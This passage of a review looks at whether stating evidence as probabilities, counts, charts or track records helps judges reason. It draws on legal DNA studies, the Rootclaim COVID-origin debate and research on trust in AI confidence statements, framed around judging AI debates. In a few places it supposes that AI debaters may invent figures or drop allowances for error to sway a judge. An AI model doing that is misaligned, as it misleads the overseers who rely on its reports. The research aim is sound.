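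Diagrams and training raise success further. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews evidence that visual aids raise the success rate from 4% to 26% with percentages and from 24% to 47% with counts. Adding a diagram to a problem stated in percentages can therefore help about as much as restating it in counts. In one training study the paper describes, by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, about 60% of people could solve problems after learning Bayes' formula, but only about 20% could five weeks later. People who had learned to turn percentages into counts reached 75% to 90% and kept most of that gain. Some of those who learned the formula stayed at about 70% when the researchers paid them for correct answers, and a few said they had practised to earn the money.

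All of this concerns understanding and calculation. It probably matters less for an AI judge, which can do sums like these without help.

### Counts in a rape case

The gain also appears in legal problems. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) tested 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany, who each read two realistic rape case files. In one case the victim had identified the defendant, and in the other the police had found him by searching a DNA database. Each participant read one file with the expert's statistics as percentages and the other with the same statistics as counts.

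In the researchers' example, 10 million men fit the description of the attacker. About 10 of them have the DNA profile from the crime scene, and the laboratory would report a match for all 10. It would also wrongly report a match for about 100 men without the profile. So it would report a match for about 110 men, and the chance that a man with a reported match has the profile is 10/110, or 9%. If all 10 million men were equally likely to have left the DNA before the test, the chance that a man with a reported match left it is 1/110, or 0.9%. The percentage version gave the profile's frequency as 0.0001% and the false-match rate as 0.001%, and participants had to combine these figures themselves.

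The success rates below for this experiment come from Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000), in *Communicating Statistical Information*.

| Participants | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts | Wrong with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students | 16% | 46% | 54% |
| McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis | 4% | 24% | 76% |
| Law students, DNA case | under 1% | 44% | 56% |
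| Legal professionals, DNA case | 13% | 68% | 32% |

With percentages, more than half of the answers came from subtracting the profile's frequency from 100%, which makes it seem nearly certain that the defendant is the source. Half of the participants had just worked through a case with counts, but this did not help them with percentages. Participants also voted to convict more often after reading percentages than after reading counts (55% compared with 33% of students, and 45% compared with 32% of professionals). About a third of each group still convicted after reading counts, even though the counts implied that the DNA alone gave only about a 1% chance that the defendant was the source. Some of them, however, also had the victim's identification as evidence.

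In a preface to Lindsey and colleagues' article, the journal's editor, David Kaye, pointed out that participants who read counts were told the numbers of true and false matches. They only had to divide, and did not need to understand conditional probability. The experiment therefore shows that people do better when an expert completes most of the calculation, but not that merely writing 0.0001% as "1 in 1,000,000" would have the same effect.

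Kaye's other objection bears on whether people notice a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues believed that when police find a suspect in a database, the profile's frequency should be multiplied by the number of people in the database. In a follow-up, 19 out of 20 students did this multiplication, using a frequency of one in a million and a database of 500,000. Kaye replied that statisticians had argued strongly that this step is wrong when the question is whether the defendant left the DNA. The search rules out everyone else in the database, which slightly strengthens the case against the man who matches, even though searching 500,000 profiles makes it more likely that *somebody* will match by coincidence. The researchers scored the students on whether they did the multiplication, not on whether they questioned it.

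### Letting a chart or a program do the multiplication

A chart can spare jurors the calculation. The legal scholar Dale Nance and the psychologist Scott Morris tested one with mock jurors in 2002. The case rested on the victim's identification of the defendant, and the defendant's mother gave him an alibi. Some jurors heard no forensic evidence, some heard only that the DNA matched, and some also heard how often an innocent man would match by chance (1 in 25) or through laboratory error (1 in 1,000). Another group heard the chance of a coincidental match as a likelihood ratio of 25, and a further group also received a chart that converted a starting probability into a final one. A juror who started at 50% would read off 96%, and one who started at 75% would read off about 99%.

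The last two groups heard the same ratio, so comparing them isolates the effect of the chart. If the chart helped, it helped only partly, because jurors in this experiment still gave the ratio much less than its full weight. *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (Nance and Morris, 2005), a later study of people from an Illinois jury pool, again found that jurors tend to undervalue match evidence.

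A chart's answer also depends on the ratio someone enters. The figure of 25 leaves out laboratory error, but including it would lower the ratio only to 24.4. In the earlier DNA example, leaving out the same error rate would raise the ratio from 999 to a million. A juror who started at 1% would then read off 99.99% instead of 91%, and nothing on the chart would show the mistake. The questionnaire in *R v Adams*, which took real jurors through a similar calculation, had the same weakness.

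Software can handle more complicated problems. BARD, short for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi, is an online system that researchers built for a US intelligence programme. Its users draw a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect which others, and enter a probability for each link. The program then calculates how probable the conclusion is. Users first work privately, then see their teammates' work and revise their own. Unlike a plain list of ratios, a network can represent overlapping evidence. In the outage example, the program would avoid counting the traffic surge twice, but only if someone thought to include the surge and drew arrows from it to both the timing and the error logs.

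Korb and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people to use the system in teams or to work alone. The 25 BARD teams had six to nine members each, and the 58 individuals had ordinary office software and could use pen-and-paper techniques. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems that the BARD researchers had written to include tempting fallacies. The BARD teams did better on each problem, by between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. An effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

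We can't tell from the trial how much of this came from laying out the probabilities, because the BARD users also had teammates and special training. An earlier experiment by the same group is more informative because it gave the network software to people working alone. It found an advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is good evidence that an explicit model helps people calculate and avoid some structural mistakes. But the information in the problems was honest, and teammates shared the aim of getting the answer right. Nobody has shown that BARD would help a judge whose network came from a debater.

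### Track records instead of ratios

An expert can also report how often people in the same field get such judgments right. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, call this *diagnostic information*. In their first experiment, 738 people, nearly all in England, read about a murder in which police had found a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Half saw one of five likelihood ratios, starting at 5. The others learned how fingerprint examiners did on a test of 100 matching pairs of prints and 100 non-matching pairs. The examiners' accuracy was 50%, 63%, 75%, 88% or 99%, depending on the version people read. In the 99% version, the examiners were right about 99 of the matching pairs and 99 of the non-matching pairs.

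People's ratings of whether the print was the defendant's rose with both accuracy and the ratio, but more steeply with accuracy. Their ratings of his guilt rose only with accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted this and concluded that track records may help jurors weigh evidence better.

The comparison is not entirely fair because the two sets of five levels do not match, as the researchers acknowledge. An examiner who is right 50% of the time provides no evidence, and one who is right 99% of the time provides a likelihood ratio of 99. A perfect reasoner who began at even odds would therefore give answers from 50% to 99%. The weakest likelihood ratio, 5, would take the same person to 83%, and the three strongest would all take them above 99.8%. Even a perfect reasoner would thus have seemed more sensitive to track records than to likelihood ratios. The experiment shows that people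 can understand a simple record of hits and misses, but not how much better such a record works than an equivalent ratio.

The second experiment, with 499 people, comes closer to testing whether people can correct an inflated number. Some participants saw a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million and were also told that examiners were right either 63% or 99% of the time. Others saw only the ratio or only one of the accuracy figures. If examiners are wrong 37% of the time, the ratio means very little. The ratio didn't distract people from this, though Ribeiro and colleagues had expected it to. Ratings that the print was the defendant's averaged 84% among people who saw only the ratio, but 66% among those who also learned that examiners were right only 63% of the time. People who saw that accuracy figure without the ratio gave a similar average rating, 63%.

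This is encouraging for debate, since an opponent who can produce a track record might persuade judges to discount an exaggerated ratio. But participants didn't have to discover the problem or decide whether to believe the record. Some may have repeated the accuracy figure, which is the right answer only for someone who starts at even odds. How the error rate is explained may also matter. Ribeiro and colleagues note that in the 1995 experiment by Koehler, Chia and Lindsey, a brief statement of the laboratory's error rate did not change verdicts. They suggest that their own participants paid more attention because they learned how researchers had measured the rate.

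### Combining two or three items

Probability chains usually involve several pieces of evidence, while most of the experiments so far involve one. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) gave 64 medical students harder problems, including one that added an ultrasound to the mammogram. Stated in counts, the problem starts with 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 of the 100, and an ultrasound is then positive for 76 of those 80. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of those also have a positive ultrasound. So 76 of the 114 women with two positive tests have cancer, or 67%.

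Only 6% of the students who read this problem in percentages solved it, compared with 38% of those who read it in counts. Results were similar for a problem with three tests. Training also helped a great deal. In a second study, 78 other medical students first read two pages on how to solve a problem with a single test. The two-test problem was then solved by 22% of those taught Bayes' formula, compared with 81% of those taught to use counts and given the problem in counts.

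The percentage version requires an assumption that the version with counts does not, and this difference matters for debate. The percentage version gives the share of women without cancer who have a positive ultrasound, 4%, but the reader has to assume that the share is the same among those who have already had a false positive mammogram. The version with counts shows this directly, because the 38 women with a positive ultrasound come from the 950 who had a false positive mammogram.

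A debater who had to use counts for the outage example would face the same question. Suppose updates cause 100 out of 1,000 outages. All 100 begin within an hour of an update, and so do 180 of the other 900. The debater must now say how many of those 180 outages would have the changed component in the logs. If the logs were unrelated to the timing, the answer would be 36. With the traffic surges described earlier, it is about 95. The component also appears in 80 of the 100 outages that updates caused, so the probability that the update caused the outage is 69% in the first case and 46% in the second. The judge still doesn't know which figure is right, but can see what to ask. A dishonest debater could just write 36, and the imaginary outages might make an invented number look like data.

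Without a prompt like this, people tend to assume that pieces of evidence are independent. Hoffrage and colleagues describe experiments by Garcia-Retamero and others in which people predicted which of two patients had higher blood pressure, using information about three drugs. Two of the drugs predicted this poorly on their own but perfectly together. Most people who believed that the drugs acted on the same system of the body discovered this, but people who believed that they acted on different systems did not. A debater who describes two overlapping pieces of evidence as coming from "separate sources" might therefore discourage a judge from looking for the connection.

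Counts also become harder to supply as the evidence accumulates. A full tree for ten yes-or-no items would end in 2,048 counts. A debater could show only the branch that fits the evidence, as the researchers did in their two-test problem, but real data on any one combination of ten items would usually be scarce.

### Long conjunctions and long lists

People also make predictable mistakes when they judge a combination as a whole. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is only 48%, like that of the seven-step plan described earlier. They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least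 one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. People seem to start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little.

This is the clearest case for writing out a conjunctive chain. A judge may well think that a plan is likely to work because each step is likely to work, and multiplying the probabilities corrects that. But the marbles had known probabilities and were independent by design. When people must estimate each step themselves, the multiple-stage fallacy can make the product too low. Counts are also not always the better format. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study by Stegmüller and others in which people judged the chance that two things were both true, such as having cancer *and* testing positive. People did better with percentages than with counts in three of the five ways of presenting the problem.

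Listing the possibilities that a hypothesis covers, by contrast, tends to make it seem more likely. According to the support theory that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (not the Koehler who studied DNA evidence) published in 1994, people's judgments of a hypothesis depend on how it is described, not only on which events it covers. The judged probability of A against B is the support for A divided by the total support for A and B. A more detailed description tends to increase a hypothesis's support, because the details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated an average 58% chance that a death was due to natural causes. When students instead estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%.

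Suppose a debate judge gives "the update caused the outage" a support of 6 and "something else caused it" a support of 4, which gives the update a 60% chance. The opponent then divides "something else" into traffic surges, hardware faults and other causes, and the judge gives them supports of 3, 3 and 1. The update's chance falls to 6/13, or 46%, although the judge has learned nothing new about the outage. This might be an improvement if the judge had forgotten about surges. But a debater could lower the update's chance just as well by listing many far-fetched causes, and the judge can't use the theory to tell the two cases apart.

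Support theory is about dividing up hypotheses, and no experiment seems to have directly tested whether dividing up evidence has a similar effect. The footwear examiner in *R v T* could have reported his four ratios separately or only their product. Separate ratios might be more persuasive, because people discount large ratios much more heavily than small ones. Nance and Morris's jurors treated a ratio of 25 as if it were between 4.5 and 9. If jurors responded to two independent items in that way and multiplied the results, they would reach an effective ratio between about 20 and 81, which is more than people often give a single ratio of a million.

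That is only a hypothesis, and people may not multiply their own reactions like this. In Ward Edwards's experiments in the 1960s, people saw several coloured balls drawn from one of two containers and judged which container they came from. Even though the evidence arrived as separate balls, people revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Splitting evidence into weak items could even lower people's belief in the claim it supports if the debater described the items in words, because of the weak-evidence effect.

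If splitting does work, it would help honest and dishonest debaters equally to overcome a judge's reluctance to accept strong evidence. An experiment could give some judges a single ratio of 1,000 and others ten independent ratios of 2, which multiply to 1,024. A third group would get ten ratios of 2 for items that overlap so much that together they are worth only 4, with enough background information for a careful reader to work this out. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of splitting, and the third would show whether judges notice when a chain's inputs are wrong.

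## How did two judges handle a long debate argued in Bayesian numbers?

In most of those experiments, researchers supplied the numbers and nobody disputed them. In a debate over the origin of COVID-19, human debaters argued for about 15 hours over both the facts and the ratios, and two human judges then wrote out their own calculations. The judges ruled against the side that had built its case on Bayesian arithmetic, and that side still says the judges used the numbers wrongly.

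### The bet

The fullest account is *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2024). Alexander held the stakes for a $1,000 fee, and the debate moved him from about 50% to 90% confidence in a natural origin.

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that publishes evidential chains on disputed questions. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, including that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, took the bet. He argued that the virus had reached people from wild animals on sale at the city's Huanan Seafood Market. The stake was a large part of his savings, but he expected any fair judge to have an 80% chance of siding with him. The chance of both judges going against him would be 20% × 20%, or 4%,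 if their votes were independent, which is unlikely when both watch the same debate.

The debaters advertised for judges on a forum for readers of Alexander's blog and agreed on two scientists. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with a doctorate from MIT and experience in mathematical virology. The debaters paid each judge $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. Each judge could vote for either side or declare a draw. The judges were much better prepared than a typical juror, but they knew less about the evidence than the debaters did. In his closing argument, Wilf said that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world.

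In each of three video sessions, both sides spoke for an hour and a half, then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The first session covered the early cases. Miller pointed out that the first confirmed patient was a vendor at the market and that half of the first 40 had links to it. Wilf replied that doctors had missed earlier cases and had looked hardest for patients with market links. Miller answered that infections doubled about every 3.5 days, so an outbreak that started four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times and produced 256 times as many infections as the later hospital figures suggested. Wilf thought the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

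Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the second session, on genetics. The virus has a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect cells in the human airway. The site appears to come from an insertion of 12 letters of genetic code, and Deigin said that no other known virus in its family has one. In 2018 the Institute had joined a grant proposal, DEFUSE, to add such sites to bat viruses. Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, that engineers would have chosen a more standard site, and that the Institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to start from. Deigin answered that laboratories often hold unpublished samples.

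The third session was about how much each fact should count. Both judges then voted for Miller.

### The numbers each side and each judge used

Alexander put the four calculations into a common form. In the table, a number above 1 favours a leak and a number below 1 favours a natural origin. Multiplying down a column gives the final odds, apart from rounding.

| | Miller | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren |
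|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of a leak, if the Institute had the virus | 4.4 | 80 | 128 | 165 |
| First known cases were at the market | 1/4,000 | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Insertion of 12 letters | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Unusual details of the insertion | 1/1,000 | 1.25 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Chance that the Institute made such a virus | 1 in 1 billion | 1/5 | 1/333 | 1/2,000 |
| All other evidence | 1/2.7 million | 2.7 | 1/5 | 10 |
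| **Final odds of a leak** | **1 to 5 × 10²⁰** | **533 to 1** | **1 to 1,300** | **1 to 285** |

The totals are more reliable than the separate entries, because the four calculations had different structures and Alexander had to rearrange them. Wilf gave several sets of numbers during the debate. His column shows the ones he later asked Alexander to use, so it isn't a record of what the judges heard.

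Some steps in the chains weigh evidence, and others are conditions that must all hold. Miller's "1 in 1 billion" comes from multiplying the probabilities of eight conditions, including that the Institute had a suitable virus, found it interesting and kept the work secret. Alexander criticised this calculation as a multiple-stage fallacy. Miller has since said that he may have counted secrecy several times.

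Both judges gave a leak higher starting odds than Wilf did, because they thought natural coronavirus pandemics were rarer. Wilf expected one every 20 years, van Treuren one every 66 and Stansifer one every 160.

Van Treuren explained his starting figures. He put the chance of a natural pandemic at 1.5% a year, based partly on how often flu pandemics had occurred over the past century. For a leak, he multiplied a 5% annual risk of an accident by a 50% chance that the Institute would have wanted to make such a virus, a 1% chance that it had a close enough virus to start from, and a 10% chance that it worked on a large enough scale. The product is 0.0025% a year, so his starting odds were 600 to 1 against a leak, before he accounted for the pandemic starting in Wuhan.

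Van Treuren thought Rootclaim's estimate of a 15% annual risk of an accident was much too high. He objected that its examples of past accidents were poor comparisons. One was a 1979 anthrax release from a biological weapons plant, which worked on a far larger scale than the Institute. Such choices made him doubt Rootclaim's objectivity. He also saw no credible evidence that the Institute had a secret virus of the right kind, although Rootclaim gave this a 50% chance.

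But he adjusted two of his own estimates in favour of a leak. He thought 1% was a more sober estimate of the accident risk, but used 5% because of Rootclaim's evidence and his own uncertainty. He would have put the chance of a suitable virus at 1 in 1,000, but used 1 in 100 because he found it odd that the Institute had not shared its database. Together these changes made his result 50 times more favourable to a leak. Without them, he would have ended at about 14,000 to 1 for a natural origin.

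Stansifer also seems to have been generous to the losing side. According to Miller, Stansifer thought his starting odds were far too favourable to a leak but used them anyway. He also believed that the pattern of contaminated samples inside the market favoured a natural origin by a factor of 15, but left this out of his main calculation. Neither judge gave any weight to the failure to find an infected animal, which Wilf counted as 4 to 1 for a leak.

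### Did the arithmetic decide the verdict?

One judge, Stansifer, wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before he reached his calculation. He doubted that the method was appropriate, but thought it only fair to try it after criticising Rootclaim's version at length. The other judge, van Treuren, wrote about 10,000 words and reached a view by ordinary judgement as well as by calculation. He was relieved when the two agreed, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the same person chose the numbers and held the opinion. Alexander quotes him as saying that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because the choice of inputs still relies on intuition.

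The factual arguments mattered because they changed those inputs. Van Treuren, for example, assigned 1% to a suitable virus because he thought Miller had clearly won that part of the debate.

The judges' written calculations show that the dispute over the market mattered most. Miller argued that about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so an outbreak that began elsewhere had only about that chance of first appearing there. Stansifer accepted this figure and divided it by a 20% chance that a natural outbreak in Wuhan would start at the market, which gives 1/2,000. Van Treuren divided 4 in 10,000 by 40%, which gives 1/1,000.

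If only this entry is changed to Wilf's 1/2, Stansifer's odds fall from 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin to 1.3 to 1. Van Treuren's go from 285 to 1 for a natural origin to 1.8 to 1 for a leak. This supports Wilf's claim in *COVID origins debate* (2024), his reply to Alexander, that the case for a natural origin depends on the market. But with his market figure the judges would have been close to undecided, far from his own 533 to 1.

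Wilf also complained that people forget to divide by the chance that a natural outbreak would start at the market, which he put below 3%. Both judges did include this step, but with higher figures. Had they used 3%, Stansifer would still have reached 195 to 1 for a natural origin and van Treuren 21 to 1. The 1 in 10,000 matters more, and whether it is right is largely a factual question. Wilf argued that seafood markets attract early clusters, citing later COVID outbreaks at other such markets when China had almost no cases. Miller replied that imported frozen food had carried the virus into those markets. A judge had to decide who was right about this before a formula could help.

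### Moderate numbers against extreme ones

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, explained his defeat differently. He had kept his ratios moderate to allow for the chance that his arguments were wrong, while Miller had offered extreme ones. When the judges could not tell who was right, Wilf wrote, "their result was some average of the two", and this favoured Miller.

An invented example shows when this would happen. Suppose two pieces of evidence are each really worth 1,000 to 1, but for opposite answers, so they should cancel. A cautious debater claims only 20 to 1 for the evidence on their side, and a bold one claims the full 1,000 to 1. Each says the other's evidence is worthless, a ratio of 1 to 1. The judge can't decide between them and averages the two claims about each piece. The judge could use an arithmetic average, which adds the two numbers and halves the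 total, or a geometric average, which multiplies them and takes the square root.

| Averaging method | Cautious debater's evidence | Bold debater's evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 4.5 | 1/32 | 7 to 1 for the bold debater |
| Arithmetic, with each ratio stated in favour of the side offering the evidence | 10.5 | 1/500 | 48 to 1 for the bold debater |
| Arithmetic, with every ratio stated in favour of the cautious debater's answer | 10.5 | 1/2 | 5 to 1 for the cautious debater |

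The two arithmetic results contradict each other because averaging 1,000 with 1 gives about 500, while averaging 1/1,000 with 1 gives about 1/2. A judge who averages this way can reverse the verdict just by choosing which answer to put on top of the ratio. The geometric average doesn't have this problem, but debaters can gain by exaggerating. If the bold debater claimed 100,000 instead of 1,000, the result would rise from 7:1 to about 71:1.

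Wilf's complaint is therefore reasonable in principle, but it does not describe what these judges did. The geometric average of the two sides' totals in Alexander's table is about 950 million to 1 for a natural origin, while the judges ended at 1,300 to 1 and 285 to 1. Averaging the two final probabilities would have given about 50%, because a probability cannot fall below zero, however extreme the odds. The judges' numbers for individual pieces of evidence don't match the averages either. Both judges were much closer to Miller's figure on the market, where the geometric average is 1/89, and much closer to Wilf's on the chance that the Institute had made such a virus, where it is about 1/70,000.

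A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. Wilf said that he could have put the chance of the insertion arising naturally at one in a million, but he offered a ratio of 20 to leave room for error. The judges used 20 and 25. They also accepted something close to Miller's figure for the market, which left no such room. If Stansifer had used a million for the insertion and changed nothing else, he would have ended at 38 to 1 for a leak. There is no reason to think he would have accepted a million, since Miller had arguments against it. But a judge who accepts each side's figure for its own best evidence penalises a side that has left room for error. AI debaters trained against such a judge would probably learn not to leave any.

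The right size for the discount is hard to determine. Wilf compared extreme ratios to a one-in-a-billion DNA match, a figure that ignores laboratory error. Alexander agreed in principle but warned that caution can go too far. Someone who cautiously gave a 1% chance to each of 100 reasons the sun might not rise tomorrow would be left with only a 37% chance of sunrise. In his own calculation, Alexander cut the market ratio from 10,000 to 500. He divided it by four because a natural outbreak might have begun elsewhere in Wuhan, and then by five, partly because Wilf was so sure of his position. He did not claim that the five was more than a guess.

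Wilf suggested a check that judges could use without expertise. Suppose one piece of evidence favours a natural origin by 10,000 to 1 and another favours a leak by 10,000 to 1. Whichever answer is true, a 1-in-10,000 coincidence has happened, so a mistake in one of the ratios is probably the better explanation. Alexander found this convincing and lowered some of his ratios. He added that people should expect some coincidences when they search through many features of a virus.

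Miller replied that he had never meant his extreme total seriously. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander accepted this and apologised for presenting the numbers unfairly. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak, to show where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Miller responded with a slide that multiplied about twenty factors to get roughly 10²⁵ to 1 the other way. Afterwards Alexander let Wilf substitute his adjusted figures, but Miller, who cared less about the calculation, never prepared any. His explanation answers the criticism of his total, which the judges did not adopt anyway, but not the criticism of his 1 in 10,000 figure for the market, which he argued for in earnest and the judges largely accepted.

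### A short chain that points the other way

A few factors can produce an extreme result. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, used four ratios, all favouring a leak: 2.3 for the outbreak occurring in China, 20 for its occurring in Wuhan rather than elsewhere in the country, 27 for the pattern of cases without a known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern among the market's vendors. Their product is about 14,900 to 1.

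Each ratio after the first is correctly conditioned on the location already counted. None looks extreme, and the total odds would be even only if the four ratios were about 11 times too high on average. But the judges thought the first known cases at the market favoured a natural origin by at least 1,000 to 1, while Levin's two ratios for the pattern of cases multiply to 324 in favour of a leak. Levin and the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same outbreak, though they were not measuring exactly the same thing.

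A colleague asked the statistician Andrew Gelman, an expert in Bayesian methods, whether Levin's analysis was sound. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), Gelman answered that he didn't know. He thought the main difficulty was the probability of the data under each hypothesis, rather than the prior odds. One problem was how the analyst chooses which facts count as data. Another was that "lab leak" and "wet-market leak" are *composite hypotheses*, each covering several stories.

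For example, suppose that some feature of a virus has a 50% chance of appearing if a laboratory modified the virus, and a 1% chance if the virus is natural, whether or not it leaked from a laboratory. If modified viruses account for half of the probability of a leak, the feature's ratio in favour of a leak is 25.5. If they account for only a tenth, the ratio is 5.9. Two analysts could agree about all the biology and still reach ratios that differ more than fourfold. A commenter on Gelman's post said he handles this by dividing each hypothesis into narrower ones and calculating them separately. That makes the assumption visible, although someone still has to choose the weights.

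Gelman had not studied the biology, and said that checking the analysis properly would take more work than he wanted to do. He still thought it reasonable to publish such analyses so that epidemiologists could criticise them. Gelman needed no help with the mathematics, so his answer suggests that a judge in an AI debate may follow every step of a probability chain and still be unable to tell whether to believe it.

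### What one debate cannot settle

The verdict can't be checked, because the origin of the virus is still in dispute. Weissman (2026) argues that a laboratory origin is much more probable, while Rasmussen, in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, defends a natural one. The two judges' agreement is also limited evidence that they were right, because they heard the same arguments from the same people. Miller had slides ready for almost any objection, and Wilf afterwards wanted future debates to take place in writing. Nobody ran a version of the debate without numbers, so the effect of the numbers can't be separated from the effect of Miller's skill or of the evidence itself.

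Viewers' reactions suggest that numbers can persuade people but can also make them distrust the method. In *Bayesian Reasoning on Maps*, one viewer recalls that Rootclaim's presentation had looked sound and at times swayed them, until they watched the debate and worked through the question themselves. Another, in *Rootclaim covid origins debate*, reports going from 65–80% confidence in a leak to below 10%. This viewer also came to distrust such calculations in complicated cases, because two well-prepared sides had reached estimates that differed by a factor of more than a trillion.

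Even people with no stake in the bet reached very different totals. Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, calculated odds of about 17 to 1 and 25 to 1 for a natural origin. Stansifer's 1,300 to 1 is almost 80 times Alexander's figure. They all favoured the same answer here, but in a closer case a gap that size could separate someone who is 90% sure of an answer from someone who gives it 10%.

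Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in the Rootclaim method and see whether they reach similar answers independently. Wilf doubted that this would convince many people, but had no better idea. The test would show whether the method is consistent, but checking its accuracy would require questions with known answers.

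## Do people believe an AI more when it gives numbers?

People do not reliably trust an AI more when it states its confidence as a number, and in one large experiment percentages did slightly worse than words. But people who compare two options tend to favour the one that looks better in numbers, and an AI that makes more factual claims tends to be more persuasive. None of this research tests a probability chain. Most of it pairs one person with one AI that has no opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Some of it uses questions with known answers, unlike the COVID-19 debate, so researchers can check whether people believe the AI when it is right.

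### Percentages compared with words

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Below it was a label ("high confidence" or "low confidence"), a percentage (85% or 30%), some sources or nothing. Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

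Trust was lowest with percentages and highest with plain labels, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations, and neither format differed reliably from showing no confidence rating. People may also have interpreted the two formats differently. An 85% rating implies a 15% chance of error, while some readers might take "high confidence" to mean 95% or more.

The level of confidence mattered a little more consistently than the format. People rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, even though the researchers had assigned confidence levels without regard to correctness. Percentages did not reliably widen the gap between high- and low-confidence ratings more than words did. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the format no longer affected their trust, but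 the judge of a real debate may never learn this.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, most of whom said they preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. They disagreed about what a percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

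The same word can also suggest different probabilities to different readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes research in which some people took "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others near 50%. AI models convert such words into numbers much as people do, but they are more biased than people by what they already believe about a statement. An AI judge might therefore take "likely" to mean a higher probability when it already agrees with the debater. A percentage avoids this problem if the judge knows what it is a percentage of.

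### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Most AI answers come with an explanation but no stated probability, so users have to guess how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these guesses with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model computes for its answer. The 301 participants read answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

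The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by checking how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The score was between 75% and 78% for the models' internal confidence, but only 59% or 60% for the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the exam questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

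In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in answers that began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% at this with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of the model's confidence.

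Steyvers and colleagues found a stronger response to stated confidence than Warren and colleagues did, perhaps because participants in the Steyvers study saw many answers with different levels of confidence and could compare them. A judge who reads several ratios in a debate can also compare them. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, also found that phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in an AI and less likely to agree with it.

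Steyvers and colleagues found that participants judged the accuracy of the model's answers better in the subset of cases where its wording matched its internal confidence. But the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They rarely knew the subject, so recognising that the AI was probably wrong did not tell them what was right. A debate judge choosing between only two answers could make better use of knowing that one is probably wrong. The models in the study are now several generations old, but people still find it difficult to judge an unfamiliar subject from an explanation.

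More detail about uncertainty does not always help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when an AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer made them less likely to click links or search the web. Some people may treat a display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking, as Warren and colleagues' interviewee did.

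### More claims, less accuracy

A probability chain also gives a judge more claims to deal with. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied how the number of claims relates to persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Most of them talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

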